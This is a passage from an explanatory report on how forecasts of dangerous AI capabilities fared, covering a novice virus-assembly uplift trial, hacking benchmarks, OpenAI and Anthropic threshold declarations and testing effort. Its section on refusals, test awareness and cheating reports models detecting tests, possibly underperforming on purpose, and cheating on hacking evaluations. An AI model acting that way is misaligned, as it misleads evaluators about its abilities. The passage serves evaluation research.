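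The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, they showed the necessary knowledge, so their difficulty was judging when to apply it. The grading may be harsh, because a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's could lose points. The decisions also came from drug discovery and genomics, where experts search for something new. A novice following an established procedure may need much less of this judgement.

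Developers have begun to build tests closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. The company argues that older benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. Forecasts of scores on tests like these might predict practical help better than forecasts about the virology test, but nobody has yet shown that the scores predict how well novices do.

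No single explanation accounts for the whole gap. Wrong advice is the best documented cause, at least for assembling DNA, but the 29 people who got past it still failed more often than not. The gap is also less certain than it looks because the numbers are small. The main result alone is consistent with either no help or a doubling of the success rate.

### Studies of other tasks and other people

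Studies with computer-based tasks have found larger effects, though the early ones did not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews two of these early studies. In an OpenAI study, 100 people planned parts of a biological threat, and those with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with only the internet. RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were between teams with and without AI. The more recent study by Zhang and colleagues used much stronger models, and novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

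This sequence is consistent with uplift growing as models improve, but the tasks also changed. OpenAI and RAND mainly asked for plans, while Zhang and colleagues set problems with checkable answers. A person can solve far more of those problems with AI and still write an unworkable plan. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with PhD-level training averaged 0.64 on written planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

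Anthropic's participants also had more expertise than Active Site's. Experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help them more. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters only about novices, so the forecasters' error does not show that people overestimate how much AI helps trained biologists.

Laboratory evidence is much more limited. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found some sign of a benefit, but its ten novices were too few to confirm it. Active Site intends to repeat its trial regularly, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

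Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, less than an estimate of the cost of one leading biology benchmark. But it took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide.

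### Forecasts for a repeat trial

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and surveyed them again. Of the original 77, 65 took part. They lowered their estimates of epidemic risk only slightly, but most cut their forecasts of how novices with AI would do in future trials. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to finish all three tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it repeated the trial in 2030.

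In a group of 77, these percentages mean five or six successes in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030, compared with four in 2025. The forecasters agreed closely about 2026. The middle half of their answers fell between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one successful participant.

The forecasts resemble the expert panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, which turned out far too low. In both cases, forecasters started from a low recent result and added a modest gain. Parry and colleagues wonder whether the pattern will repeat.

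The 2026 forecast may be too low even if models have not improved. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI multiplied the chance of finishing all three tasks by about 1.3. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 1.3 gives nearly 9% for novices using the models of mid-2025. The count of four successes that the forecasters saw may have been slightly low by chance, although the internet group's rate is also uncertain.

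Better models would add to this. Suppose a 2026 model led all 60 people who requested materials to the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and 41% of them then assembled the DNA. That would be about 25 people instead of 12. If the other tasks went as before and the chance of finishing all three also doubled, about 10% would finish all three, close to what the forecasters expected for 2030. This calculation is optimistic, because the extra people would probably be less skilled in the laboratory than the 29 who found the right approach in 2025.

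Success rates also may not jump as benchmark scores have, because a participant has to complete all three tasks and only 18% of the AI group produced the virus. Even perfect advice about DNA could not raise the overall rate above 18% unless models also helped more with producing the virus. A new model can raise a benchmark score as soon as somebody runs the test, but a novice using it would still need manual skill and enough time in the laboratory.

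The 7% forecast for 2026 therefore seems more likely to be too low than too high, but probably not by as much as the virology forecast was. A repeat trial of the same size might not settle the question. Eleven or more successes among 77 people would be good evidence of an underestimate, because that would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 7%. But if the rate had already reached the 11% forecast for 2030, the trial would produce that many successes only about one time in five, so it would usually fail to show that the forecasters were four years too slow.

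## How threshold definitions change the verdict

In the laboratory trial, Active Site could count how many novices finished each task, but a developer decides by its own judgement whether to declare that a model has reached a threshold. The developer can also rewrite or drop the threshold before the forecasts resolve. A forecaster can therefore judge the models' capabilities correctly and still wrongly predict what the developer will declare.

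### What OpenAI's levels measured

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described four levels of risk, from low to critical, in each of four areas. A model reached medium for hacking if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed. A Cybench score does not measure this gain in productivity. OpenAI listed tests that might support a rating, but its examples used placeholders such as X and Y instead of scores. It called the levels speculative and expected to refine them. The company's leadership would decide each rating after hearing from an internal safety group, and the board could overrule them.

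A model could reach some levels in more than one way. For autonomy, a model reached medium if it could either carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented server, or complete well-specified coding tasks in a toy project. The coding tasks are simple programming, whereas renting a server without help sounds like a step towards acting beyond human control. A forecaster who pictured only the server would have given too low a probability of a model reaching medium.

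The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would report a higher level in each area by the end of 2025. These were the median forecasts and the outcomes that Epoch AI recorded:

| Area | Change | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
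| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Category removed | None |

The Brier score is a standard measure of error for probability forecasts:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The three resolved forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse.

These scores are close to what good forecasts would produce. Even if the three probabilities had been exactly right, the expected average score would have been 0.23, because forecasts near 50% score badly whatever happens. At those probabilities, all three events would have happened about 12% of the time if they were unrelated, and more often if the same improvements in models drove them all. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the probabilities were too low.

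The timing is slightly stronger evidence. OpenAI declared medium risk for autonomy with o3-mini and for hacking with Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Both declarations came before mid-April 2025, though participants had given only 60% and 65% chances that they would come at any point that year. Epoch AI thinks these two forecasts went fairly well because hacking and autonomy depend heavily on coding and computer use, where participants already expected fast progress.

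### Two questions that OpenAI's rewrite disrupted

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework, which changed the definition used in the biology question. Under the old definition, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave anyone with basic training enough help to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Under the new definition, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High only if it enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, with its help measured against the tools available in 2021. Helping an expert develop a new threat now counts only towards Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research.

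On 8 May, Binksmith and colleagues reviewed the survey and expected the biology question to resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked the risk. No OpenAI model had reached the new High level yet. In July, the company gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Epoch AI then counted the question as a yes in its final report. It quoted the old definition and judged that GPT-5.2, a later model, seemed to meet the part about helping non-experts.

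The Metaculus copies of the survey's questions about hacking and autonomy resolved as yes. The copy of the biology question was still unresolved in July 2026, seven months after its deadline, and showed a 10% forecast.

Epoch AI's answer is defensible. The old definition covered known biological threats, and both definitions are about people with only basic training, so a model that truly met the new definition would probably have met the old one too. The main reason it might not is that the new definition compares models with the tools of 2021, and a model could easily be more useful than those tools without adding much to what was freely available in 2025. Read literally, though, the question was whether OpenAI would report a score of high in a category that no longer existed by July.

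OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category after deciding that it did not meet the company's new criteria for tracking a risk, one of which is that severe harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing and pointed to the old critical level for persuasion, which described content strong enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests.

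A strict judge could have resolved the persuasion question as no, since OpenAI did not report a high score by the deadline. The same judge might also have resolved the biology question as no. The average Brier score over all four questions would then be 0.13, about half the 0.26 under Epoch AI's resolutions. The forecasts and models are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from how the judge interprets the resolution rules after OpenAI changed its policy.

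### Declaring as a precaution

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the capability that the High level describes. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

Even someone who had perfectly predicted ChatGPT agent's test scores would have found it hard to predict from them that OpenAI would declare it High. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored best among the models at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert. SecureBio found it roughly as capable as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions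 of that kind, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged one and a half.

OpenAI gave the same explanation in August, when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology. Anthropic had done something similar in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of rules on security and misuse. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing these rules while its most recent model still didn't need them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 required ASL-3, but it explained that its policy lets it use "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". It kept testing the model after the release.

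In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for hacking with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three tests covering hacking competitions, weaknesses in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because none of the tests includes a well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had reached High.

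On two of the tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. The two models did equally well in the competitions, and on web applications GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. OpenAI had only been unable to rule out High capability, but a reader of the post would think the company had confirmed it.

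### How far a precaution moves the date

A simple rule describes these decisions. The developer declares a threshold once the probability that its model has crossed it rises above some cut-off, c:

declare when P(crossed) > c

How early this happens depends on how uncertain the developer is and how fast models improve. Suppose capability doubles every D months, and the developer's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ doublings. Let T be the date on which its best estimate reaches the threshold. At time t, the estimate is (t − T)/D doublings above the threshold, or below it if t is earlier than T. The probability that the model has crossed is then:

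P(crossed) = Φ((t − T) / (σD))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. At T itself the probability is 50%, because the true level is as likely to be above the best estimate as below it. Setting the probability equal to the cut-off and solving for t gives the date of the declaration:

t = T + σD × Φ⁻¹(c)

Suppose a developer's models double in capability every six months. Its estimate of a model's capability has a standard deviation of one doubling, and it declares a threshold reached once the probability that a model has crossed it is 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.10) is about −1.28, so the declaration comes 6 × 1.28, or about 7.7 months, before the expected crossing. If the expected crossing is at the start of January 2027, the developer declares the threshold reached in May 2026. A forecaster who predicted January 2027 agrees with the developer about the expected crossing, but her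 forecast looks almost eight months too late when measured against the declaration.

Other cut-offs give very different dates for the same models:

| Cut-off | Date of declaration |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 months before the expected crossing |
| 10% | 7.7 months before |
| 25% | 4.0 months before |
| 50% | At the expected crossing |
| 90% | 7.7 months after |

Better tests would bring the dates closer together. With an uncertainty of half a doubling, the 10% cut-off leads to a declaration only 3.8 months early. The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but a developer usually judges a model shortly before releasing it, so a declaration may be delayed until the next model is due.

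OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so nobody can calculate how many months its precaution added. But the rule changes what the 30% forecast for biology can show. If OpenAI's cut-off was around 10%, its declaration meant only that it saw at least a 10% chance that the model could help a novice in the way described. Someone who put that chance at 30% could have agreed with the announcement.

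Even so, 30% was not a good forecast of the declaration. A participant who thought the real capability had a 30% chance, and knew that OpenAI would act on a much lower chance, should have given the declaration a far higher probability. Many of the participants' written reasons were about what models could do for non-experts, so they may have overlooked OpenAI's precaution. If so, their mistake was partly about how the company would act. The laboratory trial found little benefit for novices that same summer, which also makes it hard to conclude that participants had simply underestimated the models.

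Precaution cannot explain why the dates experts forecast for the virology test were so late, because no developer had to decide whether that result was dangerous.

Participants also answered before OpenAI gave its clearest hints that its models were nearing the threshold. Binksmith and colleagues quote the company's report on Deep Research, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats and said it expected them to cross the threshold soon. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, the month before the declaration, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach High.

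In November 2025, OpenAI made a similar forecast about hacking. It judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold but that its models would cross it soon, and it classified a model as High less than three months later. These forecasts were accurate, but they deserve less credit than an outsider's would, because OpenAI judged the outcome itself and could see results for unreleased models.

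### Reasons to declare late

Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold restricts what the company can do with it. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches Critical, the company has to stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. A developer in a close race therefore has a commercial reason to decide that its model falls just short. In the invented example, a developer that waited until it was 90% sure would declare 7.7 months after the expected crossing, and the same January 2027 forecast would look too early.

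Some survey participants expected OpenAI to understate its risk levels for this kind of reason. Epoch AI thinks they gave the incentive too much weight. It considers this only a small part of the error in the biology forecasts, because the same incentive would have applied to hacking and autonomy.

Developers do not always declare a threshold crossed when they are unsure. In early 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, while acknowledging that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Instead of declaring the threshold crossed, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for its strongest future models. In May 2025 Anthropic had resolved a similar doubt by applying the stricter standard. A forecaster who inferred from the 2025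 case that Anthropic declares early would have been wrong about Opus 4.6.

A developer can also delay a declaration by making the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI partly did this in biology when it rewrote its thresholds in April 2025 and moved help for experts from High to Critical. But it seems to have made the hacking thresholds easier to reach. The old Critical level described a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in all software projects, and the new one requires this only for many well-defended critical systems. At the High level, the targets changed from "hardened" to "reasonably hardened". Forecasts made before the rewrite were therefore about different thresholds from the ones OpenAI later applied.

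OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework did little to help outsiders predict where the company would set the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the new document does not discuss the details of the capability tests. The three hacking tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex report are more informative, but OpenAI published that report on the day it announced the High level.

Companies can change the safeguards that a declaration requires without changing the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 update allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. In the month it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Less demanding safeguards give a company less reason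 to delay a declaration, so weakening them could lead to an earlier declaration and make forecasts of when the threshold would be reached look too late.

These pressures work in both directions, and their sizes are unknown. The published cases from 2025 and early 2026 mostly involve early declarations, but a company that quietly waits leaves less evidence than one that announces a precaution.

### A government order that came after release

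Forecasts about government action have a similar problem. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

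Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was arguably a stronger step than blocking a release, since people were already using the models. But it did not count as blocking a release, because Anthropic had released them before the order.

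On a strict reading, the experts' forecast is still unresolved and the order does not affect its score. If the threshold is read more loosely, the event happened within days, and the forecast appears to have placed it too late. The government cited national security, so even an order issued before release might have led to disagreement over whether it was made on "safety grounds".

Panel members who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. The June order fits that description well, so these members could score best on predicting the kind of government action, even if they did not foresee how soon it would come.

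## How the effort put into testing changes the verdict

A benchmark score depends on how hard the testers tried, though not on what a company decides to announce. If testers put little effort into an early test and much more into a later one, AI seems to have improved faster than it did, and people who forecast its progress correctly seem to have underestimated it.

### Scores as lower bounds

A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools, clearer instructions or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that a test can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. In a hacking test the paper cites, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the weaknesses of one common type. When other researchers built a better agent around the same model, it exploited 71%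 on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

GPT-4 Turbo stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from capability elicitation. Usually the model and the testing method both change, and the rise in the score has two parts:

total gain = (new model, high effort − old model, high effort) + (old model, high effort − old model, low effort)

The first bracket is the gain from a better model, and the second is the gain from better elicitation. Separating them requires retesting the old model with the new method.

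Suppose a model scores 30% on a hacking benchmark with a simple agent, but would have scored 45% with a better one. A forecaster starts from the 30%, expects better models to add 20 points within a year, and predicts 50%. A year later, a new model scores 65% with the better agent. Better models added 20 points, as she expected, but the measured gain is 35 points because the agent also improved. Her progress ratio is therefore 35/20, or 1.75, which would make her seem to have badly underestimated AI progress.

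Correcting only the starting score makes her forecast look even worse. With a start of 45% and the same forecast of 50%, the ratio is 20/5, or 4. She based her forecast on the lower starting score, so a fair correction has to change both the starting score and the forecast.

She did make a mistake if the question was about the best published score, because better testing was one way to raise that score. Participants in the AI Digest survey were predicting published scores. Its Cybench rules, which Manifold copied, allowed tools and other techniques as long as they gave the AI no unfair advantage and computing costs didn't exceed a human's wages for the same task. Participants therefore had to predict the testers' effort as well as the models' ability.

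### How much effort adds

Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified using a simple agent with three tools and a limit of 50 messages, and it scored about 33%. The best public agent using the same model scored 62.2%. Public agents like this one often have separate instructions for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

The researchers expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026 and simple agents to reach it 22 months later. Tools also matter in ordinary work. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people who had used Opus 4.5, most said they would rather lose access to the model than to Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

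Testers also decide how long a model may work. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task when it calculates its cyber trend, but allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks. It keeps the lower limit for the trend so that it can compare models over time, and because without that limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

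A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. One of its simulated company networks would take an expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Raising the limit 20-fold greatly lengthened the time horizons at an 80% success rate:

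| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| The best models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |

At either limit, the best models' horizon was 3 to 3.5 times as long as the other model's. Comparing the 40 minutes with the 14 hours would suggest a 21-fold improvement, but most of that is due to the higher limit. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated before April 2026, a sixfold gain would take about a year.

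Low token limits distorted test results less in the past, because many older models soon stopped improving when given more tokens. But AISI found that leading models since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger in hacking tests. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that results in the simulated networks kept improving as the computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off.

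A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI first tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulation no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model itself had improved, but someone who looked only at the name might credit better testing. The number of attempts also mattered, because at a 30% success rate, a single attempt would have missed the ability 70% of the time.

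### The outdated Cybench score

The AI Digest survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score. But about a month before the survey closed, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government testers, reported that OpenAI's o1 model had solved 45% of the tasks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the organisers did not know about this result.

The extra ten points came from o1 being a better model, not from more effort in testing. The American institute gave every model ten attempts at each task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35%, the same as in the survey. Under the same conditions, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks, while Claude solved 14.

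Starting from 45% and keeping the forecast at 62% raises the progress ratio from 1.7 to about 2.2:

(82 − 45) / (62 − 45) = 37/17 ≈ 2.2

This calculation assumes that participants would still have said 62% if they had known about o1. Some might have, if they based their forecasts mainly on how hard the tasks looked. Others probably started from the current score and added an expected gain. If the median participant had still expected a gain of 27 points, the forecast would have been 72% and the ratio only 1.4.

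The forecasts could also have risen by more than ten points. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score by 22 points, and the median forecast after the announcement was about 40 points higher than before. However, the institutes' report also contained a reason for caution, because o1 solved 79% of the easiest of the British institute's own hacking tasks, while Claude solved 90%. Nobody asked participants how these results would have changed their forecasts, so the 2.2 figure can't show how they would have forecast with better information.

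The 45% also allows ten attempts at each task, while Opus 4.5's 82% was for single attempts. On single attempts, o1 scored 34.5%, so the survey's 35% happened to be almost exactly the right starting point for a comparison with the final score, although participants were forecasting a score that allowed ten attempts.

### Whether hacking tests start with less effort

If developers put less work into raising scores on hacking tests than on coding tests, hacking scores would have more room to jump once someone put in that work. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would outscore simple agents by only 11 points on Cybench, compared with 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because testers had put far less effort into it.

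The 2025 jump in Cybench scores seems to have come from better models rather than a late burst of testing effort. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a code editor and a terminal in an environment with standard hacking tools, and the American institute had given o1 much the same. On single attempts, o1 scored 34.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 82%. Some of the rise may have come from longer attempts, because the institute stopped each one after 100 messages and o1 was still solving more tasks after other models had levelled off. But Anthropic's results rose from 60% for Sonnet 4.5 to 82% for Opus 4.5 in two months, most likely because the model was better.

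The formula's error is larger when the forecast and the result reflect similar effort. Anthropic's set-up was more like the simple agent of Pimpale and colleagues than an optimised one. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 55% for the simple agent, which makes the miss 27 points instead of 16.

Extra testing effort can't explain the surprise of April 2026 either. AISI kept the token limit and the simple agent the same, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were still far above the trend.

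By then, coding scores also had plenty of room to rise with more testing effort. AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. Performance on TerminalBench, one of the software benchmarks, was still rising at ten times the budget typically reported for public tests. If hacking tests once had more room than coding tests for late jumps, that gap had probably narrowed.

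Testing effort is a better explanation for why forecasts of SWE-bench Verified were too high. The 62.2% score already included 29 points from a better agent. Extrapolating from the best scores assumes such gains will continue, but there is less to gain from improving an agent that is already good. Barnett and Thiergart also think that future models may depend less on specially built agents. If so, simple agents would catch up with optimised ones, and the best score would rise more slowly than the models improved.

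FrontierMath shows how a starting score from a high-effort test can make forecasters look too optimistic. OpenAI's test of o3 gave a higher score than Epoch AI's, and Open Philanthropy notes that o3 used much more computing power to answer than earlier models did. Participants who answered after the o3 announcement expected a gain of about 27 points. In Epoch AI's own tests the gain was 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. The ratio of actual to expected gain is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.6 when OpenAI's score is the starting point.

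On generous assumptions, these factors could explain a little over half of the gap between the progress ratios for hacking and coding. If participants would have raised their Cybench forecast by ten points had they known about o1, and if the whole shortfall on SWE-bench Verified occurred because the gains from testing effort had run out, the ratios would be 1.4 for hacking and 1.0 for coding, instead of 1.7 and 0.8.

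Better testing probably explains well under half of the gap between hacking and coding in the survey. The missing o1 score reflected a better model, not better testing. The survey's starting score for SWE-bench Verified was also out of date, and correcting it in the same way would lower its ratio to about 0.6 and widen the gap again. The rest of the gap must have some other cause, which could include chance.

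### Refusals, test awareness and cheating

A model that refuses to attack a system fails the task however skilled it is, so safeguards can make a model look weaker than it is and make forecasts of hacking ability look too high. Refusals had little effect on the Cybench comparison. The institutes tested a version of o1 without its full safeguards, and Anthropic found that refusals did not lower Opus 4.5's performance.

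Models may also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside its closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one human operator. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that detects a test might deliberately underperform, which would make its score too low. AISI's experiment gives no estimate of this effect on scores.

Cheating, by contrast, can make a model look more skilled than it is. A score is a lower bound on a skill only if the model used that skill, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. In one test of web research, Anthropic found three more answers that Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended routes, but marking them wrong lowered its score only from 83.97% to 83.73%. Hacking tests may offer more opportunities to cheat, because hacking involves looking for unintended ways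 into a system.

### Why effort cannot explain the novice trial alone

In the laboratory trial, novices had to get useful answers out of the models on their own. AISI finds that leading models far surpass people with doctorates on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone falls well short of the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory. If novices got less out of the models than an expert would have, AI looked less useful than it could be, and forecasts of its benefit looked too high. Weak elicitation could therefore have made people seem to underestimate AI at hacking and overestimate it in the laboratory.

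For the trial, however, forecasters had to account for weak elicitation, because Parry and colleagues asked how novices would do, not how much an expert could get out of the same models. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that, for misuse in general, the ability that matters is the part people can draw out. A forecaster who expected novices to use the models well was wrong about novices, and testing the models more thoroughly would not make that forecast right.

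A larger computing budget might not have helped much either. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. This result is only suggestive, because HealthBench does not involve laboratory work. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, but a novice growing cells may wait days to find out whether a model's advice was good.

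Better answers would have closed only part of the gap between the 27% forecast for novices with AI and the 5.2% result. Even on optimistic assumptions, perfect advice about the DNA would have raised the result only to about 10%. Better use of the models might also have helped novices produce the virus, but it would have had to help a great deal to close the remaining 17 points.

Testing effort also does not affect the results of the group without AI. Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well those novices would do, and better prompts, better tools or larger computing budgets could not have changed that part of the error.

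## How much the resolved forecasts can show

Testing effort and changing definitions explain only part of the difference between the two records, and the rest of the difference depends on very few forecasts. Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few AI forecasts overall have resolved to check people's calibration. Even fewer forecasts of dangerous capabilities have resolved.

### Four underestimates out of five

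At most five forecasts of dangerous capability erred in a clear direction. Four underestimated AI: the AI Digest survey's median for Cybench, the date by which experts expected AI to beat a team of virologists, the 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biology rating to high, and AISI's cyber trend as it stood before April 2026. The fifth overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory with AI. Two of the five are doubtful, because AISI did not offer its trend as a forecast and one event can't show that 30% was wrong.

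A sign test measures how easily luck could produce such a one-sided record. It ignores the size of each error and treats its direction as a coin toss. The chance of at least k underestimates in n forecasts is then:

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

If luck alone made each forecast an underestimate or an overestimate, five forecasts could come out in 32 equally likely ways. Five of these have exactly four underestimates and one has five, so the chance of at least four is 6/32, or 19%. That is far too high to rule out luck. Twelve underestimates in fifteen forecasts would be the same proportion, but luck would produce at least that many less than 2% of the time.

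Even a convincing sign test would show only that people underestimate dangerous capabilities, as they do general ones. If 70% of general forecasts are too low and forecasts of dangerous capabilities are no different, there is a 53% chance that at least four of five forecasts of dangerous capabilities would be too low, so the record so far is about what a shared bias would produce.

The test also assumes that the five errors are independent, and they aren't. OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists, and ChatGPT agent, the model that brought the high rating, was roughly as capable as o3 in SecureBio's tests. Counting the underestimates involving these two models as one leaves three underestimates in four errors, and at least that many would occur by chance 31% of the time. All four original underestimates followed the arrival of reasoning models. If they all came from a single mistake about those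 models, the record contains only one independent underestimate and one overestimate.

General benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

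Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If ρ were 0.3, five forecasts would provide as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones, and twenty only as much as 3. Adding more forecasts could never raise this above 3.3. Asking more questions about the same year's models therefore adds little, and forecasts made in other years would add more.

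### Which forecasts enter the record

As with dates, underestimates of scores can be identified earlier than overestimates, because a record score can exceed a forecast at any time, while a forecast can't be confirmed as too high until its deadline. The expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was already too low when the Forecasting Research Institute published it.

Researchers also give large misses more attention. After one or two of the virology study's thirteen capabilities arrived early, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that experts were underestimating current models. Overestimates are easy to overlook, such as when 143 Metaculus forecasters expected the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of April 2026 to be 164 and it was 159. But the laboratory trial got attention because AI did worse than expected, so publicity probably exaggerates the size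 of errors more than it skews their direction.

The choice of questions could bias the result in either direction. People tend to write a question about a danger when it already looks close. If it is close, it soon arrives and cautious forecasts look too low. If it looks close only because people are worried about it, the forecasts look too high, which may be part of what happened with the laboratory trial. The record also omits dangers that nobody thought of, which may include the biggest surprises.

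The studies also surveyed different groups. The virology study recruited faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering-biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. The AI Digest survey mostly reached people who already followed AI. The biologists may have predicted too late a date for the virology test because they used AI so little, which would make dangerous capabilities look harder to forecast than they are. The survey's error on Cybench may make dangerous capabilities look too easy to forecast, since a typical security expert might have expected even less progress than the survey's respondents did.

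Cotra, who answered the whole survey, reports on Planned Obsolescence that she did fine on OpenAI's risk levels but overestimated progress on most benchmarks. Her record alone would suggest that people are more prone to overestimate general capabilities than dangerous ones.

On balance, these effects probably make underestimates of dangerous capability look more common than they are, because early resolution always biases the record that way and the others can bias it either way.

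### Whether good benchmark forecasters deserve trust on risk

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Educated members of the public did much worse than the forecasters, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, but no evidence that they beat extending the trend.

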